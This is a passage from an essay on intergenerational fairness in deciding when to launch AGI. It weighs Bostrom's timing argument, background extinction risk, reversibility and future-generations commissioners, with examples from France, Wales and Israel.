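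A 60-year-old might accept a high risk of death to launch AGI now, because she would gain nothing from waiting 50 years. In his timing argument, Bostrom counts only people now alive, so he gives great weight to her interests and none to those of people born later.

Delaying AGI also poses risks to future people. If other causes, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year and AGI would eliminate that risk, waiting 50 years would mean about a 5 percent chance of extinction from those causes. The delay would then have to lower the extinction risk from AGI by about 5 percentage points to offset this. People who care equally about the future can therefore disagree about when to launch AGI because they estimate these other risks differently.

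Later generations would benefit from a hasty AGI launch if it succeeded, but would never exist if it killed everyone. If only the complaints of people who will actually exist count, then no one in those generations could complain about extinction, however large the risk. Anyone who argues for patience on their behalf has to believe that their never existing would be a loss, or point to outcomes they would live to suffer, such as a permanent dictatorship.

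### What fairness can still require

Fairness between generations can rule out some ways of imposing one-sided risks, though it cannot rule out all such risks. For example, we can avoid decisions that later people could not reverse. A French law of 2006 requires any deep repository for nuclear waste to remain reversible for at least 100 years, so that people can change the plan if they find a better one. For AGI, the same concern is a reason not to give one company, government or machine permanent control. Reversibility also creates risks, since an open repository is easier to break into than a sealed one, and a way to take control of an AGI could help a future tyrant as well as a future parliament.

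We can also limit how much we reduce humanity's margin of safety. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If natural disasters had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year, our species would have had only about a 5 percent chance of surviving this long. The natural risk is therefore probably no higher than 1 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 4,000 over a 25-year generation. This estimate is rough because only a species that survived could make it.

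A generation that took a 1 percent chance of extinction to get AGI would use up 40 times as much. If every generation did the same, humanity would have only an even chance of lasting 1,700 years. A generation that expected AGI to remove other dangers could defend a larger risk, but it would have to show that the total risk went down. It could not defend the gamble by pointing out that its parents had left it nuclear weapons, because each generation could then use the previous one's recklessness as an excuse.

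Finally, someone can speak for later generations when governments make these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals for trustees, special offices and constitutional rules. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot veto their decisions. A commissioner for AI could require developers and regulators to explain which of their decisions are irreversible and why those decisions cannot wait. The commissioner would not have to oppose AGI, since later generations may benefit from it. But the office would depend on the people it was meant to restrain. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not appoint a successor when his term ended.
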